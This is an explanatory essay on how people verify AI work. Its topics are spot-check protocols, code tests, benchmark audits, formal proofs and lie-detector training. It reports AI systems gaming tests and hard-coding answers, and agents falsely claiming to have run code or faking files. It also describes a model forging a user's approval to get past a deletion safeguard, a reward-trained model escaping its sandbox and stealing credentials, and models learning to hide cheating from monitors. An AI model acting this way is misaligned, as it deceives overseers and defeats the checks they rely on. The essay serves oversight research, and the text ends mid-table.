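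1. The reviewer decides how great a risk of accepting a false claim is tolerable, for example 5%. The evidence starts at 1.
2. After each passed check, the reviewer divides the evidence by *b*, an upper limit on the probability that a false claim passes.
3. The reviewer accepts the claim once the evidence reaches 1/0.05, or 20. If the time for checks runs out first, the reviewer rejects it.

The limit *b* allows for mistakes. If a false claim passes a correctly performed check with probability at most *q*, and the reviewer performs the check correctly with probability at least *c*, then *b* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). This assumes the worst case, in which a false claim always passes when the reviewer performs the check incorrectly.

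The rule works because the average evidence for a false claim never rises above its starting value of 1. Each check multiplies the evidence by 1/*b* with probability at most *b*, and otherwise reduces it to zero and ends the review. If the evidence reached 20 in more than 5% of reviews of false claims, the average would exceed 1. So the reviewer accepts a false claim at most 5% of the time, even if the model adapts its replies to earlier questions.

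One worked example is a claim about the product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying large matrices takes a lot of arithmetic, but checking the product with a test Freivalds published in 1977 is much quicker. The reviewer tosses a coin for each column of the model's answer to decide whether to include it, adds up the included columns, and compares the total with the one the original matrices imply. A wrong answer passes at most half the time.

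If the reviewer never makes a mistake, the evidence doubles with each pass, from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The fifth pass takes it past 20, and a wrong answer has at most a 1/32 (3.1%) chance of getting that far. Zhang and colleagues assume a reviewer who performs each check correctly about 99% of the time, which raises the limit to 3.3%. If the model also replies adequately 99% of the time, the reviewer accepts a correct answer at least 91% of the time.

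The schedule is much harder to certify. Suppose it has 100 requirements and the reviewer performs each check correctly 90% of the time. A single conflict may violate only one requirement, so *b* is 1 − 0.9/100, or 0.991, and the reviewer needs 332 passed checks. Over that many checks, the reviewer would almost certainly make mistakes that could lead to rejecting a valid schedule. Going through the 100 requirements once would be far better. Similarly, a reader who wants to confirm that all 20 references in an answer exist should just look up all 20. Even with perfect checking, the rule requires 59 passes because random draws repeat.

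A few checks can therefore support a verdict on a whole answer only when any error in the answer would show up in many of the possible checks. An error in a matrix product makes at least half of the possible tests fail. An error in a schedule or a reference list may show up in only one item, and a misleading omission may not show up in any of the quotations.

### What the protocol assumes

The limit on false acceptance does not require an honest model, but the claim must have a definite truth value and stay the same throughout the review. Someone must also show that a false claim has a known chance of failing each check, whatever the model replies. The reviewer must be reliable at every stage, even if the model presents correct information in a confusing way, and an average success rate from past reviews would not establish that. The limit does not cover errors in the records, so a false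 statement in a source would pass.

Zhang and colleagues did not test the protocol on people, and the reliability figures in their examples are only illustrative. They ran simulations in which one language model questioned another, but without prescribed checks or the acceptance rule. In one test, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 defended a wrong answer to each of 198 difficult science questions. The smaller Haiku 4.5 accepted 12 of these answers, or 18 when Sonnet was told that the reviewer was a smaller model.

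The results were worse on the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, where Sonnet had no instruction to deceive. Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged and only 25% of its right ones. A dialogue may therefore provide no evidence about whether the answer is right if the reviewer can't perform informative checks.

### Spot checks on a single model

Another limitation of debate is that it assumes one of the two models argues for the truth and is as capable as its opponent. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) look for protocols that need only one model and don't require it to be honest. They consider tasks whose result depends on many separate judgments, made by a human expert or looked up in a database. The model reports all the judgments, and the reviewer can check only a few.

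No efficient protocol of this kind can work for every task, because if one wrong judgment can change the result, the reviewer has to check them all. Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore require the task to be robust, meaning that the result stays the same even if a small share of the judgments are wrong. For example, suppose the result can change only if more than 1% of the judgments are wrong. If the result is false, a random sample of 300 judgments would then miss every error less than 5% of the time, whether the task involves ten thousand judgments or ten million.

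One proposal is to make tasks more robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against random mistakes, but not against a mistake that most of them share. Some results are also fragile by nature. For example, a single bad clause can ruin a contract.

A spot check also fails if the model can adjust its later answers to fit the earlier questions. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), the reviewer saves the model's state and restores it before each question, so no answer can depend on the reviewer's other questions. This works only if the model has no outside memory that survives the reset. In a small experiment where a simple program for recognizing handwritten digits supplied the judgments, the reviewer typically needed about 76 of them to verify a result that depended on as many as 67 million.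 The researchers chose robust calculations, so the experiment shows that the method is efficient but not how many real tasks it suits.

### Tasks that do not break into checkable parts

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that some of the most important tasks don't fit these methods. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, helped propose debate in 2018 and worked on GopherCite. The paper's main example is a safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next AI system is to secretly pursue goals of its own. Releasing the system to find out would be unsafe, so researchers rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on other models.

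Their first objection is that the parts of such a task may need as much judgment as the whole. For example, one part might be deciding how much an experiment on a specially trained model reveals about the next system. Experts may disagree about this, and no record contains the answer. A program could confirm that the assessment quotes the experiment correctly, but it couldn't settle that disagreement. The researchers accept that dividing a task is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is true.

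Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Saunders and others which suggests that even a simple division of an argument among judges can fail. Each judge saw only one step. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

The second objection is that errors can occur together. Suppose ten papers each conclude that the next system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. All ten will be wrong once in ten billion cases if the errors are independent, but once in ten cases if the 10% comes from an assumption they all share. AI systems that write many papers are likely to share assumptions, because they have the same training and often the same weights. Human reviewers also share biases. A reader could verify every quotation in the ten papers without learning anything about the shared assumption.

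The protocol of Zhang and colleagues does not assume that checks are independent, so correlated errors do not invalidate its mathematics, but they do make its inputs harder to justify. The reviewer must be reliable enough at every check, even after an earlier mistake. Someone who misunderstands a rule will probably misapply it each time, so a 99% success rate across many reviewers doesn't mean that this reviewer will get the next check right. For a safety assessment, it is also unclear what the complete list of requirements would be, or how likely a false conclusion is to fail any one check.

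An AI system could select a few key papers so that reviewers have less evidence to combine. But then the reviewers would have to trust its selection, just as judges with a single consultant had to trust that consultant's choice of quotations.

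## Code, tests and formal proofs

Running a model's code tests the code itself, while looking up a reference shows little more than that the cited work exists. If a model writes a function to convert dates and the function converts ten test dates correctly, it already does part of what the user wanted. The check also needs no outside index, so a missing entry can't cause a false alarm. But a test covers only the inputs that someone chose, and an agent can sometimes pass a test without doing the task.

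### A function that passes three tests

Suppose someone asks for a function that decides whether a year is a leap year, and the model writes this:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The function answers yes whenever the year divides evenly by 4. It passes all three of its tests and fails on a year that nobody tried:

| Year | Function's answer | Correct answer | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
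| 2023 | no | no | yes |
| 2024 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2000 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1900 | yes | no | no |

A year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. The function ignores this rule, and the test for 2000 doesn't expose the mistake because 2000 is divisible by 400. A reader who sees a century year on the list may even wrongly assume that the tests cover the rule.

A leap-year function that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4 is wrong for three years in every 400, so a test on a random year has a 0.75% chance of exposing the bug. A hundred random tests would miss it 47% of the time, and it takes 398 to have a 95% chance of finding it. Someone who knows the calendar needs only one test, for 1900. A program could try all 400 years of the cycle, but most functions have far too many possible inputs for that. A function that takes two 64-bit integers has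 about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

A model that can see the tests can also write code that works only on the tested inputs. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by a nonprofit research institute, reports that agents hard-code answers to tests. In the leap-year example, a function could answer yes for 2000 and 2024 and no for every other year. It would pass all three tests but misclassify 95 of the 97 leap years from 2000 to 2399. Hiding some of the tests prevents this trick, but the hidden tests still cover only a sample of the possible inputs.

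### Claims to have run the code

"This code works" and "I ran this code" are separate claims. A model can write a correct function without running it, or run a faulty one on a few easy inputs. Tests provide evidence that the code works, while a tool log can settle whether the model ran it. The software around the model keeps this log, which records each command the model issued and what came back. A program can search the log for the command and compare the recorded output with the output in the answer, much as it compares a citation with the log of search results.

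The surrounding software has to produce the test log, because a model could invent its own. The log also has to show which version of the code ran, because a model can test its code, change it, and then report the old result as if it covered the change. Comparing the tested file with the final one would catch that. A claim such as "I reviewed the code carefully" can't be checked against the log.

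In April 2025 the research lab Transluce published a study of false claims by a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 that it had run code. The model had no tool for running code but often claimed to have done so. In one conversation it said that it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the results into its answer. In another it gave a number that it said it had tested and found to be prime. The number was not prime, and when the user objected, the model attributed the error to a copying mistake. Transluce suggested that o3 might invent such accounts partly because it could not see its own reasoning from earlier turns, so it had no record to consult when a user asked how it had reached an answer.

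Later agents do have tools, and researchers have tested their honesty by making those tools fail. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave 11 agents tasks with faulty tools, missing files or incomplete instructions. The agents frequently guessed, simulated a result or switched to another source, then gave a confident answer without mentioning the problem. When they could not download a file, several created a fake one. A program that checked only whether the file existed would accept the fake, but the failed download would appear in the log.

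Developers' own tests suggest that newer models make fewer false reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, both at their highest reasoning setting. On coding tasks chosen to elicit misleading reports, including false claims of completed actions and checks, Sol's reports misled the user four times as often as Astra's. On tasks where the search tool was unavailable, Sol's answers failed to disclose this ten times as often. OpenAI ran these tests without the instructions its products use to prevent such behavior, and warns that the coding rates do not reflect ordinary use.

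Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 falsely claims to have finished a task less often than earlier Claude models. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a company's review of the previous generation's system card, reports that 4.6% of Fable 5's summaries of its coding work were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Each company tested its own models on its own tasks, so these results can't show which company's models are more honest.

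The improvement also may not extend to other kinds of honesty. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than its recent models, because it more often agreed to say something it knew was false when instructed to do so and the harm seemed low.

Serious misconduct is much rarer in everyday work than in tests designed to provoke it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that on about 0.25% of coding tasks taken from OpenAI's employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as making up research results. When OpenAI simulated Astra's behavior on such tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misconduct than Sol. However, OpenAI identified misconduct by judging the model's written reasoning, and it found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating details there. Some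 of the improvement could therefore be misconduct that became harder to see.

In an incident at Anthropic, software required a user's explicit approval before a deletion, and Fable 5.1 made up a quotation in which the user approved the deletion. A program could easily have caught this by searching the conversation for those words, but the safeguard apparently accepted the quotation. Anthropic's monitoring found Fable 5.1 working around safeguards like this in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked.

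### Passing the check without doing the task

If the tests are too weak, an agent can pass them and report the result truthfully without having done the task. *Veritas* (2026) measured how well the official checks in τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks, distinguish correct runs from nearly correct ones. It gave each check a correct run, two equivalent runs that should also pass, an empty run in which the agent did nothing, and several near-misses. On 89 tasks, the check classified every run correctly. On 33 others, it accepted at least one near-miss. On another 23, the empty run received full marks because the only part of the check still in use looked for required information in the agent's messages, and these tasks did not require any.

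*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) used models to look for weaknesses in the checks for 1,968 tasks, drawn from five benchmarks in which an agent works at a computer's command line. The researchers told three leading models to pass each check without solving the task, and did not show them the grading code. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. A language model classified three-quarters of the 4,848 passing runs as cheats. The researchers reviewed by hand the first 49 tasks with a confirmed cheat and found no honest solutions among the runs classified as cheats.

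The 16% figure is the share of tasks on which these models could cheat, not how often they would do so unprompted. It is probably a minimum, since more attempts or stronger models would find more weaknesses. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, reports 409 exploitable tasks out of 1,860, or 22%. Both papers count 3,632 cheating runs, so the second figure appears to be a recount of the same audit. The largest change is in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, where the number of exploitable tasks rose from 13 of 89 to 47. The first paper counted a task only once if it appeared in more than one benchmark, which may explain part of the difference. Until someone reconciles the two counts, the share for Terminal-Bench 2.0 could be anywhere from 15% to 53%.

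A third audit, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), found far worse results. It used a coding agent to examine the design of ten popular benchmarks for ways to score highly without doing the work. The agent found 219 flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving any tasks. Unlike the models in the other audit, this agent could read the grading code. A single flaw in a shared grader can also make every task that uses the grader exploitable. Common flaws included running the agent and the grader in the same environment and leaving the correct answers where the agent could reach them.

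Such flaws have already distorted published scores. The developers of the model IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed that it solved 81.4% of SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. Wang and colleagues report that it copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' own histories. Excluding those answers lowers its score to about 61%, although it might have solved some of those problems without copying.

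With a stronger model, the distortion can be much larger. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to estimate how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete, measured by the time a person would need. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that the estimate ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treats the cheating attempts. METR considers none of these values a reliable measure of the model's ability. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication, but the result is unfavorable to the company.

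### Repairing the checks

Zhong and colleagues use three language models to repair weak checks. The first tries to pass the check without solving the task, and the second changes the check to block the method the first one used. The third then tries to solve the task as intended, and the change stays only if that attempt passes. The cycle repeats until the first model can't find another way to pass without solving the task, or the budget runs out.

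On KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast code for graphics chips, the method cut the success rate of publicly known cheats from 62% to 0%. On Terminal-Bench, it cut the rate only from 50% to 39%, across 77 tasks. KernelBench uses one grader for all its tasks, so each repair protects every task. Each Terminal-Bench task has its own tests, and a repair to one task's tests often doesn't help another task.

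A repair can also create false alarms. To save time on KernelBench, the researchers checked each repair against a single reference solution instead of a fresh honest attempt. Some repairs blocked a legitimate programming technique that the reference solution did not use.

Zeng and colleagues add a step before the repairs. They copy only the agent's expected output into a clean environment and grade it there, so the agent can't tamper with the grader directly. They then had Claude Opus 5 attack 102 Terminal-Bench tasks at each stage:

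| Share of attempts that passed | Original checks | Separate grading | Separate grading and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Cheating with hints about known tricks | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Cheating with access to the grading code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempts | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, made these repairs. It read the grading code, which let it find weaknesses it might otherwise have missed. This is encouraging for scalable oversight because it means a weaker system can improve a check on a stronger one.

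The third row shows that Opus 5 still cheated successfully in almost two-thirds of its attempts when it could read the repaired grading code. A developer can hide the code, but a model in training makes many attempts and receives a reward after each one, so it may learn what the grader accepts without seeing the code.

Honest attempts continued to pass because Zeng and colleagues tested every repair on legitimate solutions. When they made a single round of repairs without those tests, the pass rate for honest attempts fell to 83.0%.

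Opus 5 could initially cheat without hints on 295 tasks across three benchmarks, including KernelBench. After the repairs, it failed to cheat in all three attempts on 201 of them. Those 201 tasks may still be insecure, because a cheat that works one time in five would fail three times in a row about half the time.

Wang and colleagues also repaired four benchmarks that had no fundamental design flaws. The share of tasks their agent could exploit fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and on two of the four it reached zero within three rounds. The benchmarks with fundamental flaws would need a redesign first.

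### What a model learns from exploitable tasks

Loopholes in a benchmark make its scores wrong, and loopholes in a training task also reward the model for exploiting them. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested how far the resulting habits spread by training a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 80 real training tasks that they knew to be exploitable. They thought ordinary training could plausibly produce a similar model if a developer made no serious effort to prevent cheating.

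The model learned to cheat on its training tasks, then went much further in simulations. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward, tried to get around safety monitoring, and gave advice on making biological weapons when a grader seemed likely to reward it. Before this training, the model never attacked systems without authorization in these simulations. The researchers therefore tentatively conclude that cheating in training is a plausible cause of recent real incidents in which AI agents attacked outside systems.

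The model behaved well when there was no clear grader and no bad behavior would have earned a high reward. The researchers found no sign of a drive to preserve itself or sabotage research. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader, and Naboulsi notes that a monitor flagged attempts to please the grader in 27% of episodes. But the model scored as well on many of Anthropic's standard alignment tests as it had before the training. An honesty probe made of ordinary questions might also have missed the change.

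The experiment does not show how much cheating a model has to practice before its behavior changes in this way. The researchers chose all 80 tasks because they were exploitable, whereas a normal training program would contain many sound ones. But smaller spillovers do occur in normal training. Anthropic reports in its system card that some computer-use tasks accidentally rewarded Mythos 5.1 for guessing login credentials, and that related cheating then appeared in tasks it had not trained on. Anthropic audited all its computer-use tasks and removed the affected ones from future training.

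### Formal proofs

A formal proof avoids the sampling problem because it covers every case. In a proof checker such as Lean, the author writes each step in a precise language, and a program confirms that the step follows by fixed rules from earlier steps, definitions or accepted axioms. If the leap-year function had needed a proof that it agrees with the calendar rule for every year, the faulty version could not have passed. The check does not depend on the author's honesty. Lean lets an author leave a gap in a proof, but it gives a warning, and a simple command lists every assumption the proof relies on.

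Suppose an AI system writes a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and Lean accepts it. We then know the proof is valid without reading it, but someone still has to read the theorem statement at the top and confirm that it is Fermat's.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that for every whole number *n* above 2, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. If someone formalizing it forgets to exclude zero, the formal statement will be false, because 0³ + 2³ = 2³. People will notice the mistake when nobody can prove the statement.

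A mistake that makes the statement easier is more dangerous. Suppose the author writes that for any positive *a*, *b* and *c* there is some *n* above 2 for which *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is not equal to *cⁿ*. This looks similar and uses the same symbols, but the proof takes only a few lines:

1. If *a*³ + *b*³ is not equal to *c*³, then *n* = 3 is the required exponent.
2. If they are equal, then *c* is larger than both *a* and *b*.
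3. So *a*⁴ + *b*⁴ is less than *c* × *a*³ + *c* × *b*³, which equals *c* × *c*³, or *c*⁴. The required exponent is therefore *n* = 4.

A proof checker would rightly accept this, even if the author had labeled it "Fermat's Last Theorem." A model that writes its own statements and is rewarded for each accepted proof could learn to write easier statements. A person can guard against this by setting the statement before the model starts. For Fermat's theorem that takes a few minutes, because the statement fits on one line and uses only ordinary arithmetic.

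Other theorems take longer to state correctly, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to more than 10,000 pages. These groups are the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and the theorem states that each one belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions.

To confirm that a formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups matches the intended theorem, a mathematician has to check the definitions of a simple group and of every family and exception in the classification. If one family's definition were too broad, it could include groups that do not belong, and the formal theorem would be weaker than the intended one. Checking these definitions requires expertise but is far less work than checking the whole proof.

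The same difficulty arises in proofs that a program is correct. Such a proof shows only that the program meets its specification, a formal description of what it should do. Suppose the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in increasing order. A function that always returns an empty list meets it for every input. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, and for sorting those two conditions are enough. For a program that recommends medical treatments, experts would first have to agree on what a good recommendation is, and then express it precisely enough for a computer to check.

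## When partial checking teaches honesty and when it teaches evasion

A developer who can catch only some of a model's lies can still make honesty score higher on average than lying, if the check catches enough lies and the penalty is large enough. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested whether models trained with such a check become honest or learn to evade it. An undetected lie scores 2 points, a true answer scores 1 and a detected lie scores −1. The undetected lie scores highest because the experiment simulates evaluators who prefer a pleasing falsehood when they don't notice it is false.

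If the check catches a lie with probability *p*, lying earns 2(1 − *p*) − *p*, or 2 − 3*p*, on average. That is less than the 1 point for the truth only when *p* is above one third. With other scores, the truth pays when *p* is greater than (*U* − *T*)/(*U* − *D*), where *U* is the score for an undetected lie, *T* for the truth and *D* for a detected lie. A harsher penalty lowers the threshold:

| Score for a detected lie | Detection rate above which the truth pays |
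|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| −1 | 33% |
| −4 | 17% |
| −18 | 5% |

### Penalties and coverage

As the table suggests, a large penalty can make up for a weak check when every lie has the same chance of detection. This is the case when experts who recognize any lie review answers at random. Cundy and Gleave consider a case in which 10% of answers are lies and the developer can afford expert review of 18,000 answers out of 120,000, or 15%. At that rate a lie averages about 1.5 points, more than a truthful answer scores. Lowering the score for a detected lie from −1 to −5 would reduce that average to 0.95, which is less than a truthful answer scores.

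Experts can catch more lies with the same number of reviews if a lie detector picks out suspicious answers for them to check. In this example, this catches 80% of lies, with the reviews needed to train the detector included in the total, and a lie then earns an average of −0.4 points. But a detector may miss some kinds of lies every time, a problem that random review by a good expert doesn't have.

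Suppose the detector always catches eight of ten equally common kinds of lie and never catches the other two. Its detection rate is 80%, and a model that tells all ten kinds averages −0.4 points. A model that tells only the two undetected kinds earns 2 points every time. Changing the penalty from −1 to −100 lowers the first model's average to −79.6 and leaves the second model's at 2. Similarly, a heavier penalty for invented references doesn't deter citation laundering, which an existence check can't detect, so the developer needs a check with wider coverage.

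The one-third threshold therefore applies only to a model that can't tell which lies will pass. Cundy and Gleave state the same condition for their calculation of the average reward, and their experiment tests what happens when it doesn't hold.

### Training with a lie detector

They built a set of 65,000 examples called DolusChat. Each contains background facts, a user's question and two answers, one true and one that contradicts the facts. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to underage users, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The true answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies that it happened.

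Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the examples to train the detector, an activation probe. They then used it to label 58,500 other examples, and nowhere else in the training. If the detector flagged an answer, an expert evaluator who dislikes lies scored it. If not, a cheaper evaluator who prefers undetected lies did. Both evaluators were simulated. A formula turned the scores into a choice between the two answers, with the lie winning with probability

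*e*ᴸ/(*e*ᴸ + *e*ᵀ),

where *L* is the score for the lie and *T* the score for the truth. An undetected lie (2 against 1) wins 73% of the time, as the paper states. For a detected lie (−1 against 1) the paper gives about 5%, but the formula gives 12%. A gap of three points would produce 5%, and three points is the gap between a detected and an undetected lie, so the authors may have compared the wrong pair. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary from their research organization, FAR.AI, states that the truth won against a detected lie 88% of the time, which agrees with 12%.

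The main experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in two ways. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on the labeled pairs. With GRPO, a separate reward model learns to predict the evaluators' choices, then scores answers the Llama model writes during training, so training can include answers that are not in the data. GPT-4o judged whether the final models' answers were deceptive, and agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

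### What decided the outcome

Three of the trained models show how far the results differed, on 100 test questions each:

| Training method | Lies caught during labeling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The detector's accuracy mattered most for GRPO. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the GRPO models gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time, even though lying at random would have been a losing strategy once it caught more than a third. Their lies almost always got past the detector used in labeling. The switch to honesty was abrupt, but the exact threshold is uncertain because the paper gives different figures for it, from 60% to 75%.

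These models became honest even though an undetected lie still earned the most reward. Cundy and Gleave attribute this to good detectors, which let through too few lies for the reward model to learn easily what those lies have in common. With 60% detection, about 23,400 of the 58,500 lies get through, compared with about 2,900 at 95%. When Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model on the exact scores instead of the evaluators' choices, it had more information about which lies passed, and the GRPO models then needed a higher detection rate to become honest.

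That result is a reason for caution about relying on the method. The model was honest partly because it failed to find the detector's gaps, so a model that had more data or learned faster could find them and become dishonest, even with the same detector.

The second factor was how much the model explored. DPO models never try out their own answers during training, so they get no feedback on which of their lies would pass. They lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates, although *Avoiding AI Deception* mentions lying rates of up to 65% with the weakest detectors. The model had lied on 22% of the questions before this training, so a rate close to 25% is no improvement. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, however, DPO brought the rate below 10%.

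The third factor was how close the model stayed to its starting point, which was controlled by a KL penalty, as in the factuality experiments. When the detector caught about 68% of lies, strengthening this penalty cut the GRPO models' deception from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%. When the detector caught 91%, the penalty made much less difference. With a very weak penalty, the answers also became repetitive and formulaic. The penalty preserved honesty that the developer had already trained into the model, and it would presumably preserve dishonesty just as well.

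Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90%, a method with little exploration, and a strong KL penalty. They also advise keeping a separate monitor out of the labeling to check whether the model has adapted to the detector.

### Larger models

Cundy and Gleave expected model size to have two opposite effects. Lie detectors work better on larger models, but larger models also learn faster from a few undetected lies. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters and on a second model family, Qwen. Cundy and Gleave co-wrote this paper, so it is not an independent replication.

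A high detection rate again produced mostly honest models, and larger models told fewer undetected lies. When the detector caught 99% of lies during labeling, undetected lies made up 34% of the 1-billion-parameter model's answers and 14% of the largest model's. The trend was weaker at detection rates below 80%.

Both expected effects appeared. At detection rates of 80% or less, reward models based on larger models were better at preferring undetected lies to the truth. But the larger models were also more honest when reinforcement learning began, and Hollinsworth and colleagues think this outweighed the reward models' preference for undetected lies. Their evidence is a statistical comparison of finished models, so it can't establish the cause. If they are right, much of the improvement comes from larger models' initial honesty, and a large model that started out less honest might not show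 it.

They also kept every model about equally close to its starting point, so the results don't show what would happen if longer training moved a large model further away. Even under these conditions, one answer in seven from the largest model was an undetected lie, although a lie with a 99% chance of detection would average −0.97 points.

One variant saves money by penalizing every flagged answer without expert review, so truthful answers flagged by mistake are penalized too. In Cundy and Gleave's first trial of this variant, one model trained at about 95% detection lied much more than the others, possibly because of these false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues found no clear disadvantage to the variant, with 10% to 20% undetected lies at detection rates of 90% or more. The result held even with a detector that was trained on different data and raised far more false alarms.

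All these experiments pair every true answer with a lie and use simulated evaluators. In ordinary training data, many pairs contain two honest answers of different quality, or two bad ones, and real evaluators are less consistent than a formula.

### When a larger fine favors concealment

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) uses a simple mathematical model to show why penalties alone can fail. The agent in the model can work honestly, cheat overtly, cheat in a way that the monitor catches less often, or report that the task is impossible. Hochberg calls the third option concealed cheating, regardless of why the monitor misses it. Before any penalty, cheating earns a reward of 1, the same as solving the task.

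Suppose the monitor catches 90% of overt cheating and 10% of concealed cheating. Cheating costs the agent 0.05, and concealing it costs another 0.05. On an impossible task, where honest work can only end in giving up, the average payoffs are:

| Action | No penalty | Reward withheld if caught | Reward withheld and a fine of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat overtly | 0.95 | 0.05 | −1.75 |
| Cheat in a concealed way | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
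| Give up | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Withholding the reward makes concealed cheating the best choice, and the fine increases its advantage over overt cheating from 0.75 to 2.35. The monitor would flag far fewer runs after the change, so the developer might conclude that the problem was solved.

A fine above 8 would make concealed cheating worse than giving up, but only if the monitor never raises a false alarm. If it also flags 5% of honest runs, the fine has to exceed 0.80/(0.10 − 0.05), or 16. If it flags honest runs as often as concealed cheating, no fine is large enough, because honest and dishonest agents are fined equally often. Hochberg points out that the developer can't work out the necessary fine from the monitor's flags alone, because the flags don't show how much cheating it misses.

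The penalty works better on tasks that the agent expects to solve. If the effort of honest work takes 0.1 off the payoff, honest work earns 0.9 on a solvable task, more than the 0.80 for concealed cheating. It remains the better choice if the agent thinks the task is at least 89% likely to be solvable (0.80/0.9). Concealed cheating is therefore most attractive on tasks that the agent doubts it can do, which probably include finding references on an obscure subject without a search tool.

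One of the two alternatives Hochberg analyzes is to repair the task so that cheating earns no reward, whether or not it is caught. Concealed cheating then averages −0.10 and never produces a net gain. For example, software that rejects any citation missing from the search log removes the reward for citing unretrieved sources. But developers can repair only the flaws they know about, so cheating that no monitor has noticed may remain.

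The developer can also reward an honest report that the task is impossible. In the example, this reward has to exceed 0.80, almost as much as a solved task earns, to beat concealed cheating. The agent may then report hard but solvable tasks as impossible, so someone has to check a sample of the reports. Developers face a similar choice when they decide how many points to give for "I don't know." The timing of the reward may also matter. In Hochberg's simulations of a single neural network, honest reports often failed to replace concealed cheating if the reward for them was introduced together with the penalty. Rewarding them from the start of training worked in nearly all runs.

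Hochberg suggests testing whether a penalty has removed cheating or hidden it by comparing the training monitor with an independent one that the developer never uses for training or for choosing between models. Suppose a fifth of runs involve concealed cheating, and the independent monitor catches 60% of it while the training monitor catches 10%. The independent monitor would then flag 12% of runs and the training monitor 2%. If the cheating had stopped and neither monitor raised false alarms, both would flag none. Agreement between the monitors is weaker evidence, because both may miss the same cheating. The payoffs follow exactly from the assumptions, but nobody has tested whether language model training follows them.

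### A worker with two tasks

A model can also neglect the unchecked part of its work without lying about it. Economists have studied the same problem in people. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which standardized tests did not measure.

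Their main result is that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the reward should be for other tasks that compete with it for the worker's attention. They prove that the best contract can even be a fixed wage with no bonus, using the example of a home contractor whose punctuality is measurable and whose courtesy and care are not. If the contractor can shift attention freely between punctuality and care, any bonus for finishing on time draws all of it away from care. When a job done without care is worthless, the homeowner does better to pay no bonus, even if punctuality is easy to measure. The proof assumes that the contractor will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

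The outcome is different when the tasks help each other. Suppose a teacher spends *x* hours on tested skills and *y* hours on untested ones, receives a bonus *b* for each hour of *x*, and chooses the hours that maximize

*bx* + *m*(*x* + *y*) − *x*²/2 − *y*²/2 − *gxy*.

Here *m* is the teacher's enjoyment of the work, and the squared terms make each extra hour more tiring. If *g* is positive, time spent on one task makes the other more tiring, so the tasks compete, while a negative *g* means that each makes the other easier. The table compares a teacher whose tasks compete (*g* = 0.5, *m* = 6) with one whose tasks make each other easier (*g* = −0.5, *m* = 2). Both teachers start by spending four hours on each task.

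| Bonus | Hours on tested skills, both teachers | Hours on untested skills, competing tasks | Hours on untested skills, tasks that help each other |
|---|---|---|---|
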